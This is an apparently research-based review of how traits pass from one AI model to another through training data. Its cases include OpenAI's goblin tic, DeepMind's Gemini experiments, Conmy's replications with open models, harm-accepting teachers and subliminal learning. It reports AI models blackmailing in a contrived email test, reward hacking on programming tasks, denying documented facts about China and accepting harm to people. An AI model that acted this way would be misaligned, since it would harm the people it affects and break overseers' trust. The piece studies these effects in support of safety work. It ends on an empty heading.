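### Withdrawing the personality

OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions then fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of GPT-5.4 that reasons before answering. Even if the model had not changed, total mentions would drop by about two-thirds, on OpenAI's figures, if former Nerdy users started getting answers with the same goblin rate as everyone else's. The fall is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.4 had lost the habit. GPT-5.5, released in April, never had a Nerdy option but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

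OpenAI's evidence leaves at least three explanations for the rise, and more than one may be true:

- **Reused rollouts.** The SFT data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with the words. Their presence makes this explanation plausible, but OpenAI does not report what happens when it trains the same model without them.
- **The reward itself.** GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the Nerdy reward may have been active for some or all of that training. OpenAI does not say when it switched the reward off.
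- **Inherited weights.** If GPT-5.5 started from weights that already favoured the words, it could have kept the habit without any new push. OpenAI's account doesn't mention what GPT-5.5 started from.

To separate these causes, OpenAI could train four versions from the same starting weights: one with the reward, one with the goblin examples from the saved rollouts, one with both, and one with neither. If only the versions trained on the examples used the words heavily, the examples would be the cause. If all four did, the cause would be the starting weights or data that all four shared. Four full runs of a model like GPT-5.5 would be very expensive, though a smaller model might be enough.

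### Whether the repairs held

Besides withdrawing Nerdy, OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Because OpenAI made them together, even if a later model had no trace of the habit, it would be unclear whether removing the reward or filtering the data had mattered.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI instead used a written instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had published on GitHub a few days before it explained the habit. An instruction like this doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted to keep the goblins.

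The penalty that Zhao and colleagues tested would be a more general precaution because it doesn't require knowing which habit to look for. In their programming experiment, it cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tried and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. OpenAI's filter has the same limit as the K2 Team's. Filters have also failed in controlled experiments, even when they removed every visible sign of a trait.

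Checking whether a habit has gone can be difficult too. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models before OpenAI had explained the habit. The tester asked each model ten times for a creature beginning with G. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and only GPT-5.2 ever answered "goblin". Goblins appeared in two of 50 answers to a question about what the model would like to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure. The tester took this as evidence against a training reward, since a habit that came from one ought to appear in answers to such simple questions. The inference was reasonable but, going by OpenAI's audit, wrong. Arena, a site where people compare models, had meanwhile seen the creature words in its own traffic. A habit learned in playful prose may hardly show in one-word answers,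 so a few direct questions would also be a poor test of a repaired model.

There is little later evidence. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and user reports up to 1 October 2026, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It found complaints about Astra's dense wording and repeated explanations, but none about goblins. This is mildly encouraging, but the review did not count creature words, and it found few comparable measurements for any of the newest models. It recommends measuring both how often a phrase appears and how often it appears without good reason. OpenAI could publish both figures for "goblin" in each new model, tested on the kind of casual conversation where the habit used to appear.

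### Forethought's argument about inertia

The research group Forethought thinks that models will pass on much more than verbal tics. Companies write their rules for model behaviour for the near future, and OpenAI's are meant to apply only zero to three months ahead. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the resulting behaviour may last much longer, because current models can pass it to future ones without anyone deciding that they should. The essay calls this direct inertia and describes two channels for it.

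One route is synthetic data, including correct solutions saved from one model to train the next, as DeepSeek did for R1. An objection is that a company selects these solutions because they are correct, whatever values the model may have. Examples chosen to teach values are probably a small share of the data, and the company can track and replace them.

Forethought replies with an experiment on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Researchers prompted a model to look for such tricks, discarded every answer that used one, and trained a second model on the rest without the prompt. The second model still picked up the tendency, plausibly because the remaining answers still included reasoning about cheating. The essay also argues that training a model to give certain answers teaches it to be the kind of writer who would give them, so a model trained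 on huge amounts of a predecessor's text should come to resemble the predecessor. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on context, since habits taught under unusual prompts often appeared only under those prompts.

The goblin case shows a different weakness in the objection, which holds only if selecting good answers doesn't also favour other features of those answers. The score OpenAI used to select good answers also favoured answers that mentioned goblins.

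Forethought concedes that developers can probably train away narrow, easily noticed behaviours by creating examples of the opposite, but it expects more trouble with general attitudes and goals. The goblin habit was narrow and easy to notice, yet OpenAI released a model that mentioned goblins more often five months after it first counted the mentions in November 2025. A slight tendency to go easy on one company's products could last much longer, because there would be no tell-tale word to count.

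The other channel is public text, since models train on what people write about AI. Forethought cites experiments in which training on text about misbehaving AI systems made models behave worse, although later training removed most of the effect. A model might similarly learn from the web how "ChatGPT" or "Claude" is supposed to act. This can't explain the goblins in GPT-5.5, because the model was already out when the press took up the story. But there are now many articles online about ChatGPT's goblin habit, and while OpenAI can filter them out of its training data, other developers may not.

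## Gemini traits that pass through filtered training data

OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT included filtering creature words out of its training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to filter out less visible traits of Google's Gemini models and found that this often does surprisingly little. They concentrated on SFT because of an earlier result, reported in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The company's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage and compared them with the finished products. The SFT-only and finished models behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe requests and cheating in programming tasks. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour therefore seems to come from pretraining and SFT, with RL adding little. The team doesn't extend this conclusion to other companies' models, and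 the goblin habit is a reason for caution, since OpenAI traced it to an RL reward. Even in Gemini, RL may matter indirectly, through a loop of saved answers like the one OpenAI described.

The team's next study, in 2026, looked at three traits that Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT:

- Date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The team gave it 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often it expressed doubt in its answer or its reasoning.
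- Blackmail, in a highly contrived test where a model that handles a company's email comes across messages about an affair and could use them as leverage.
- Negative emotion, which the team provoked by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong. A judge model rated the intensity of the response from 0 to 10.

### Exchanging answers between two pipelines

To find where the traits came from, the team compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits after SFT. Each pipeline consists of a pretrained model, prompts and answers. The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set.

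| Pretrained model | Prompts | Answers | Date confusion and blackmail | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's | Gemini's | Present | High |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro's | Present | Lower |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Olmo's | Largely absent | About the same as with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo's | Olmo's | Largely absent | Lower still |

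Flash mostly lost date confusion and blackmail when fine-tuned on Olmo's prompts and answers, so pretraining had not fixed those traits in place. It showed both when fine-tuned on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the same prompts, so Gemini's own SFT prompts are not needed to produce them. The two runs also started from the same weights, so the difference must come from the answers. When Kimi or GLM wrote the answers, Flash's scores again broadly followed those of the model that wrote them.

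However, the students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often. Olmo is a poor comparison for blackmail because it hardly ever notices the opportunity and may not be capable enough. The Flash model trained on Olmo's answers is more informative. It noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other Flash students, but was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

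Researchers often try to trace a behaviour to particular training examples by estimating what would happen without them. This works if a few examples are responsible. But if any large part of the data is enough to teach the behaviour, removing a few examples changes nothing, even if they helped to teach it. The team therefore exchanged answers instead of deleting them, which kept the prompts the same and gave the student different behaviour to learn.

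### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team first mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to need fewer Gemini answers. The team then looked for smaller groups of prompts that might matter more. At least one of the two models mentioned a date in its answer to 734 of the 10,000 prompts and used roleplay in its answer to 540.

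Choosing which model answered these groups of prompts was enough to control the traits. When the team used Gemini's answers for the 734 date prompts and Olmo's for all the others, the student showed date confusion. When the team used Olmo's answers for the date prompts and Gemini's for the rest, date confusion went away. Swapping the answers to the 540 roleplay prompts had the same effect on blackmail. Yet when the team deleted either group and trained on Gemini's answers to everything else, the corresponding trait hardly changed.

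A calculation with invented numbers shows how replacing the date answers could reduce a student's doubt about the date when deleting them does not. Suppose the 734 date answers supply 80% of the influence on how a student handles dates, and the other 9,266 answers supply 20%. Suppose also that Gemini's answers in both groups push the student towards doubting the date 30% of the time, and that Olmo's never do. A student trained only on Gemini's answers then doubts the date 30% of the time. Replacing the date answers with Olmo's lowers this to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6%. Deleting them leaves it at 30%, because the other answers now supply all the influence and push in the same direction. The calculation assumes that Gemini's answers about other subjects make a student doubt the date, but doesn't explain why they would, which is the question that most needs an answer.

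The team thinks blackmail passes from Gemini to a student model through a readiness to roleplay. Gemini tends to treat the test as a story in which its character blackmails someone, and a student that learns to roleplay the way Gemini does will do the same. Someone trying to prevent blackmail would not necessarily think to remove roleplay. The researchers found the connection when they tested parts of Olmo's SFT data separately and noticed that one part with a lot of roleplay had a large effect.

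The team also tested groups of prompts where a model refused to answer or said it might be in a simulation. None of these groups changed date confusion more than its share of the data would predict, but almost all of them affected blackmail. In one run, blackmail increased even though the student learned from Gemini's answers to just 89 safety-related prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused, and from Olmo's answers to the rest. Replacing the answers to one suspicious group of prompts may therefore reliably remove some traits but only partly remove others.

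### The same effect in open models

Arthur Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026) repeats parts of this work with models that anyone can download. Conmy had a teacher model answer 20,000 prompts sampled in the same proportions as Olmo's SFT data, then used LoRA to train a student model from a different company on the answers. For the experiment on negative emotion, generating the answers cost about $3 and one training run cost about $30, not counting the filtering.

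The teacher in that experiment was Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that is unusually prone to distress when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The student was the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B. A judge model scored every example for negative emotion from 0 to 10, and Conmy removed the 1,011 that scored 1 or more. After training on the rest, the student still averaged 0.68 on the distress test, well above a control student that learned from Llama 3.1 70B. Most of its outbursts were mild and they were less intense than Gemma's, but it did write "My mind is going around the drain".

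For blackmail, Conmy used Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time when the test gives it a goal that conflicts with the company's plans. Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model from Nvidia that had already had chat training, did so in 7 of 150 attempts (4.7%) before it learned from Gemma's answers. Afterwards it did so in 116 of 450 attempts (25.8%), pooled over three training runs. Conmy then changed what happened to the 844 prompts, 4.2% of the total, that seemed to involve roleplay:

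| Treatment of the roleplay prompts | Blackmail by the student |
|---|---|
| Kept with Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Deleted | 26.2% |
| Kept with new answers from Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

Qwen3.5-9B itself blackmailed in 2.0% of attempts, so the replacement answers did not remove all of Gemma's influence. But this closely matches the result for Gemini, with a different teacher and a student from another company.

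Blackmail did not transfer to smaller students. The pretrained Qwen3.5-9B blackmailed in at most 1% of attempts after training on Gemma's answers. The pretrained Llama 3.2 3B did so once in 30 attempts, but Conmy doubts that this result is good evidence of its willingness to blackmail. In one version of the test it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of every character in the story, and in another nearly half of its responses broke down into gibberish or stray formatting. Qwen's result is harder to explain. It used its email tool inconsistently, but so did Nemotron, and Qwen engaged with the scenario. In one case it set aside the messages about the affair as personal and sent an ordinary warning about business strategy.

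Conmy could not test date confusion. Eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models and three newer Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Flash, summarised 64 documents dated 2026, and none expressed any doubt about the date. The test may have been too small, since zero in 64 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, or the task may have been a poor way to provoke the trait. A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind study ran a quick comparison in which two Gemma models did doubt the date, but not much more than Qwen3.5-27B. The evidence on how date confusion passes between models therefore comes from one team working with its own models.

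The remaining experiment concerned political censorship. Qwen3.5-9B often refuses to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen or the Uyghurs, or repeats Chinese state media, and a judge model rated it as actively lying about 44% of the time. Conmy trained the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on Qwen's answers to the 20,000 ordinary prompts, after removing the only four examples that a classifier flagged as touching on sensitive Chinese subjects. The student still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of 90 test questions, compared with about 1% for Llama before this training. Some of that difference may arise because a pretrained model has not yet learned to answer questions directly, so it has fewer occasions to deny anything.

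In a further comparison that avoids this problem, Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when the answers came from Qwen and fell to around 5% when they came from Gemma 3 27B, which is honest about these subjects. The new examples made up only about 3% of the data. As with blackmail, adding good answers to the relevant prompts worked much better than deleting examples, though in this case there had been almost nothing to delete.

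Censorship does not always transfer. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes an experiment in which CTGT, an interpretability company, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and expected it to inherit some censorship. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* reports that it did not. CTGT's explanation is that the teacher and student had different starting weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because Conmy's Qwen teacher and Llama student also had different starting weights. Two other differences between the experiments may matter more. CTGT's student was GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that already had settled ways of answering from post-training, while Conmy's Llama had only been pretrained. CTGT also used a different form of distillation, which adds hints at particular points. Neither experiment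 isolates these factors.

### Why deletion does so little

The simplest explanation is that mild examples get past the filter. A judge may catch an openly despairing answer but miss many slightly gloomy ones, and the student may generalise from those. Date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini answers replaced Olmo's, which fits this explanation because each answer would add a little to the effect.

Stricter filtering made little difference, which suggests that mild examples were not the main problem. Conmy ran the judge several times on the Gemma data and removed every example that any run had flagged. This nearly doubled the number removed, from 1,011 to 1,988, but the student's average score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63, which is within the variation between training runs. Almost all of the newly flagged examples were borderline. Even fainter traces may have remained in the other 18,000, but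 filtering them out would mean removing much of the dataset. For censorship, Conmy mentions early follow-up work in which answers about politics in general may be responsible, in which case the filter failed because it targeted the wrong subject.

Another explanation, close to Forethought's argument about inertia, is that the student infers a persona. The model learned to imitate many kinds of writer in pretraining, and SFT would select from them an assistant that fits all the answers. If the answers as a whole suggest an assistant that doubts dates, the student may doubt them too, even if no example mentions a date.

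In one of the two versions of this explanation, a student infers that it is supposed to be Gemini or Gemma and then behaves as it has read that those models behave. The evidence against this version is fairly strong. Conmy tested it by removing every answer that contained words such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind". The retrained Qwen student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as negative.

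The other version, in which the student infers a character from the style and content of the answers without naming it, is much harder to test. Google DeepMind treats the smooth effect of random mixtures as mild evidence for it, but many mild examples adding up would also produce a smooth effect. The team argues that all three traits can't come from a single quality of "Gemini-ness", because they responded differently to the same changes. A persona of many partly independent habits could still explain the results, but such a flexible explanation would be hard to disprove.

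Another possibility is that the SFT data doesn't cover the situation in the test, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Deleting examples can't fill such a gap and may widen it. A gap doesn't explain date confusion or blackmail in Flash, because both depended on who wrote the answers, but it is a better explanation for negative emotion.

Flash showed less negative emotion when the team trained it on Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's, and the level was about the same whichever teacher wrote the answers. Olmo's prompts may contain few conversations in which a user keeps rejecting the model's work, so none of the teachers had much chance to show a good or bad reaction. The remaining negative emotion would then come from pretraining. This fits the finding that Olmo 3 showed less negative emotion than Flash after both were trained on the same data.

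That does not explain the higher level that Flash reaches with Gemini's own SFT data. Some prompts in that data may lead Gemini to write frustrated answers, which the student then learns. Or the data may leave the right reaction even less clear than Olmo's data does. The team did not investigate this further, but it found that filtering Gemini's SFT data for negative emotion failed, much as deleting the date prompts did.

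Conmy's result seems to conflict with this, because Gemma passed negative emotion to Qwen through prompts much like those used with Flash, where the choice of teacher hardly mattered. The difference may come from the teachers. Conmy chose Gemma 3 27B because it is one of the worst models for negative emotion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not differ as much from Kimi or GLM. Flash may also have picked up enough of the trait in pretraining that a teacher could add little. Training Flash on Gemma's answers would help distinguish these explanations.

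All these accounts locate the trait in the answers that survive filtering. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) suggest that the selection of surviving prompts may also carry information. They trained students on records of AI agents using tools. In three settings, their filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the biased teacher's records, leaving examples for only 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 prompts. It removed almost nothing from the control teachers' records, which still covered all 60. Students of the biased teacher therefore saw a different selection of tasks, which checking each record separately would not reveal. The evidence that this matters is weak. Students tended to show more of the trait when fewer records survived, but the pattern could easily be chance (*p* = 0.109), and the teachers with the strongest bias also lost the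 most records. Experiments in which every teacher answers the same questions can rule this explanation out.

### A disposition passed on by correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026) ran such an experiment in *Imprinting*. Commercial models differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference a student has learned. Tang and Yen instead made several versions of one teacher that differed mainly in how willing they were to accept harm to people, to find out whether students would learn this disposition from correct answers to science questions.

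Tang and Yen started with Qwen3-32B and 22 short scenarios, each with a cautious ending and a harm-accepting one. In one scenario, a change carries a 2% chance of injury. In the cautious ending, the change waits until the risk is gone, and in the other it goes ahead because 2% is judged low enough. They trained one copy of the model towards the cautious endings and another towards the harm-accepting ones. To make the dispositions robust, they trained each copy to keep to its own kind of ending while they pushed its internal activations towards the opposite kind.

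ManagerBench tests harm avoidance by making a model that runs an operation choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, faster delivery routes would halve delivery times but create a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The original Qwen3-32B avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. Scores for knowledge, following instructions and refusing harmful requests did not change significantly.

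Each teacher answered thousands of questions, most of them about science and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 questions that every teacher, including a control trained on harmless formatting preferences, had answered correctly at least once. The training sets from the three main teachers therefore contained the same questions and only correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen used each set to train three smaller student models. The table shows how often these students avoided harm.

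| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The students followed their teachers in every case, including Ministral and Granite, which come from other companies. When Tang and Yen repeated the training of Qwen2.5 and Granite with two more random seeds, the gap between students of the two altered teachers ranged from 16.7 to 27.7 points.

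According to the abstract, distillation from the harm-accepting teacher reduces harm avoidance, but this is true only relative to students of the original teacher. Compared with the students before training, harm avoidance rose in Ministral and Granite, and its small fall in Qwen2.5 was not statistically significant. A developer who tested Granite before and after training would see harm avoidance rise from 24.1% to 28.1% and have no reason to suspect the teacher. To see the difference of nearly 17 points, the developer would need a control student trained by the original teacher.

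The effect was much weaker with altered versions of another teacher, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Granite students of its harm-accepting and harm-avoiding versions were practically identical (30.3% and 30.7%). The teacher's disposition also did not consistently change how often students complied with openly harmful requests. The students had learned a way of weighing harm against other goals, without becoming more or less safe in general. Researchers planted this disposition deliberately, and one that arises by accident might be weaker or harder to pass on. In other experiments, planted traits have likewise survived filtering across model families.

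#### Where the disposition is in the text

Reading the answers would not have exposed the problem. Tang and Yen gave both altered teachers the same beginning of an answer and compared the next token each thought most likely. They marked a position when the teacher that wrote the answer predicted the token that was there and the other teacher predicted a different one. They marked only about 2% of positions. The tokens there were mostly ordinary words and punctuation, and the most frequent ones included no terms related to harm or safety. For example, they marked 35% of the appearances of "how" in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and none in the other teacher's.

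Leaving these positions out of the training signal reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the two Qwen2.5 students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions made little difference. A small share of the tokens therefore transmits much of the disposition, though the rest of the text transmits some too. Finding these tokens also requires a second teacher with the opposite disposition, which a developer with one suspect teacher won't have.

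Tang and Yen also had other models paraphrase the answers before training. In all nine combinations of paraphrasing model and student, students of the harm-avoiding teacher remained more cautious than students of the harm-accepting one. This is compatible with Conmy's success with new answers to roleplay prompts, because those came from a model that answered the prompts afresh, while a paraphrase keeps the original teacher's reasoning and much of its wording. Over 90% of the words from the marked positions still appeared somewhere in the paraphrases Tang and Yen examined.

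Traits can also pass to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. Tang and Yen tested this with on-policy distillation, in which the students trained on their own answers and a teacher scored them. Granite avoided harm in 33.4% of scenarios when the harm-accepting teacher scored its answers and 42.5% when the harm-avoiding one did. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 28.4% and 35.8%. A developer who deletes a teacher's written answers may therefore still have a student that learned the teacher's disposition.

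#### Reducing the effect

Tang and Yen tried three ways to correct students after distillation, using Qwen2.5 and Granite students of both the original and harm-accepting teachers. One of these, fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from a safety dataset, backfired. All four students avoided harm in less than 8% of scenarios afterwards and complied with harmful requests more often.

Preference training on the same prompts, with the safer answer as the favoured one, worked better. It raised the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student from 28.1% to 65.5%, but also raised the original teacher's student from 44.7% to 72.5%. The difference between them shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0, while for Qwen2.5 it shrank only from 14.6 to 12.8. The Granite students also became less willing to accept mere property damage to achieve a goal, so part of their improvement was general caution. Preference training on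 scenarios written to resemble the test caused less of this extra caution, but it generally gave smaller gains and didn't remove the difference between the students.

Replacing answers before training closed the gap more effectively. When half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers were replaced with the original teacher's answers to the same questions, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance rose from 31.0% to 47.4%, statistically indistinguishable from a student trained only by the original teacher. Granite needed three-quarters of the answers replaced. Tang and Yen did not have to know which answers carried the disposition, so this method needs far more replacements than the targeted exchanges that worked for Gemini. It also needs another teacher that can answer the questions and doesn't have the same fault.

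## A preference passed on through number sequences

Tang and Yen's students learned from prose about science, where a teacher's attitude to harm could affect the wording. Lists of numbers leave much less room for this. In an experiment described in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest, without the owl prompt. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it named owls over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for controls. They called the effect subliminal learning.

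Numbers can encode words, as 99 97 116 does for "cat" in a standard computer code. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, therefore had another model remove any sequence that looked like such a code or alluded to cats in some other way, such as through their nine lives. Their student models, copies of the open model Qwen2.5-7B, still named cats in 67.7% of answers on average, against 2.0% for the original model.

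The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that models can pick up violent tendencies from training data that never refers to violence. Skills can pass too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and had it answer unrelated instructions. A student built from the same model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it remained far less accurate than its teacher.

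The numbers differ measurably from one teacher to another. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, prompted a model to love either owls or trains and collected its number sequences. Amram then used the base model (the version before chat training) to calculate how probable each sequence would be after a description of an owl-loving assistant and after one of a train-loving assistant. This comparison ranked a single owl sequence above a single train sequence 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For batches of 30 sequences, the figure was 96%. When Amram asked two chat models which prompt had produced the numbers, they reached 61% and 68% on the same batches. A developer who asks a chat model to inspect training data may therefore miss information that training can pick up. However, Amram's method needs a list of suspected traits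 to compare, and it was less reliable (70%) at telling owl numbers from those of a model with no special prompt.

### Why one training step moves the student towards the teacher

Part of the explanation is simple calculus that doesn't depend on language. Suppose the teacher and student both start with weights *θ*<sub>0</sub>, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *d*. Let *f*(*θ*) be the list of outputs that a model with weights *θ* gives on the student's training inputs. The Jacobian *J* is a table of how fast each output changes with each weight at *θ*<sub>0</sub>.

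1. For small *d*, the teacher's outputs are approximately *f*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>) + *Jd*.
2. The student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the starting point, the gradient of this error is *J*ᵀ(*f*(*θ*<sub>0</sub>) − *f*(*θ*<sub>0</sub> + *d*)), or approximately −*J*ᵀ*Jd*.
3. One step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* goes against the gradient, so it moves the student's weights by Δ = *ηJ*ᵀ*Jd*.
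4. The inner product of this step with the teacher's movement is *d*ᵀΔ = *ηd*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = *η*‖*Jd*‖². This is a sum of squares times a positive number, so it is never negative.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's training changed its outputs on those inputs at all, even in which random-looking numbers it chose, the student's step points at least partly in the teacher's direction.

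This does not prove that the student acquires the trait. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's training changes them by *d* = (2, 1). Only the first weight affects the numbers the model writes, so *J* = (1, 0) and the student moves by *η*(2, 0). The inner product is 4*η*, which is positive, as guaranteed. If the model's score for "owl" is three times the second weight, minus the first, the teacher's score rises by 1 while the student's falls by 2*η*, even though the student has moved closer to the teacher.

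In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show that this can't happen in one idealised case. If the teacher took a single gradient step on a single example, *d* points in the direction that most quickly improves the teacher's answer to that example. By the same algebra, the student's step can't, to first order, make its own answer to that example worse. Real teachers take many steps on many examples, which breaks the symmetry behind the result. Li and colleagues argue that a helpful component remains, but other components can work against it.

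Cloud and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers, where the effect is easy to isolate. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits, but its network also had three extra outputs that played no part in this training. The student learned only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised over 50% of digits, where guessing would give 10%.

The derivation also doesn't show that the result for one step holds over many, because *J* changes as the student's weights move. In addition, a language model usually learns from sampled words instead of its teacher's full outputs. The training algorithm matters too. Most experiments with language models use Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight. The student's movement then becomes *ηDJ*ᵀ*Jd*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors, and its inner product with *d* can be negative.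 For example, if *d* = (2, 1), *J* = (1, −1), and Adam multiplies the second weight's step by four while leaving the first unchanged, the inner product is −2*η*.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the student starts from different weights. Its Jacobian is then a different table, *J*′, and *J*′ᵀ*Jd* can point away from *d*. Transfer between unrelated models could still happen, but this argument gives no reason to expect it.

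### Steering-vector distillation

Blank and colleagues propose a more specific account of what a language model learns from the numbers. As a model processes text, each layer reads a long list of internal values, called activations, and adds its own output to them. A steering vector is a list of values that, when added to the activations, shifts the model's behaviour towards a trait. They suggest that the cat prompt affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that training teaches the student to add a similar vector without the prompt.

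Blank and colleagues measured the teacher's vector by running the original model on number prompts, once with the cat prompt and once with a neutral one, and averaging the difference in activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For the student's vector, they gave both the student and the original model the neutral prompt and averaged the difference in their activations. They compared the vectors' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. During the first 1,000 training steps, the student's vector became steadily more similar to the teacher's. In students trained on ordinary numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

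Similar directions could still be a side effect of whatever really causes the preference, so the researchers also added and removed the vectors:

| Vector | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Added it to the original model, with no cat prompt, while the model wrote numbers | Students trained on the numbers favoured cats |
| Teacher's | Removed it from the prompted teacher while the teacher wrote numbers | Students showed almost none of the effect |
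| Student's | Added it to the original model without any training | The model named cats significantly more often |
| Student's | Reset the student's activations along this direction to their original values | More than half of the effect disappeared |

This is good evidence that the vectors cause much of the effect, but Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors don't account for all of it. They also chose the layer and strength separately for different tests, so the results show what a well-chosen vector can do.

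The account explains how numbers can carry a preference for cats. Adding the vector makes the model talk more about cats in conversation. It also has small, arbitrary effects on everything else the model writes, including which number it picks next. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the arbitrary effects. The student can reproduce those effects by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference. Consistent with this, adding the teacher's vector at half strength made the original model better at predicting the teacher's numbers, closing about 32% of the gap between no prompt and the actual cat prompt.

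Students learned whatever vector the researchers had added to the teacher, even a random one with no recognisable meaning. A vector for talking like a pirate produced a student that talked like a pirate. A vector for baby talk, which had barely affected the teacher's own speech, produced no visible trait in the student. So a student can pick up a change that ordinary tests of behaviour don't reveal.

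#### Why some preferences fail to pass

This also suggests a way to predict which preferences will pass to a student. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to the original model and recorded how often it then named the animal. They compared this with how often a student named the animal after training on numbers. The two rates were strongly related (a rank correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model's answers, and none of these preferences passed to a student. Peacocks seemed to be an exception, because the vector worked but the student hadn't learned the preference after two passes through the data, though it had after ten.

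How strongly a teacher expresses a preference is a simpler measure than the vector and may predict transfer nearly as well. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the same relationship in Pythia-160M, a small open model made for research. Once they accounted for the strength of each teacher's preference, they could no longer detect any separate contribution from the vector. Their teachers had acquired their preferences through fine-tuning, to very different degrees, while Blank and colleagues mostly used prompts, so both results may be right.

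#### The role of the optimizer

Blank and colleagues also report that the preference passes only with an optimizer like Adam, and not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for every weight. The cat numbers push the student's activations slightly but consistently along the teacher's vector, while a small fraction of the adapter's weights have much larger gradients. Under SGD, the updates to those weights overwhelm the push, whereas Adam gives them smaller steps. To check this, the researchers froze the 10% of weights that had received the smallest steps from Adam and trained the rest at one common rate. The student then acquired the preference.

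Blank and colleagues conclude that the effect requires an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, but three other groups got it with SGD. Todd Nief's group used the same Qwen model and found SGD about as effective as Adam. Blank and colleagues tried that group's settings and did not get the effect, and the disagreement remains unresolved. George Morgulis and John Hewitt got the effect with SGD at a suitable learning rate, and Tang and colleagues needed a much higher rate with SGD than with Adam. Adam probably makes the effect easier to obtain.

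### Where the signal is in the numbers

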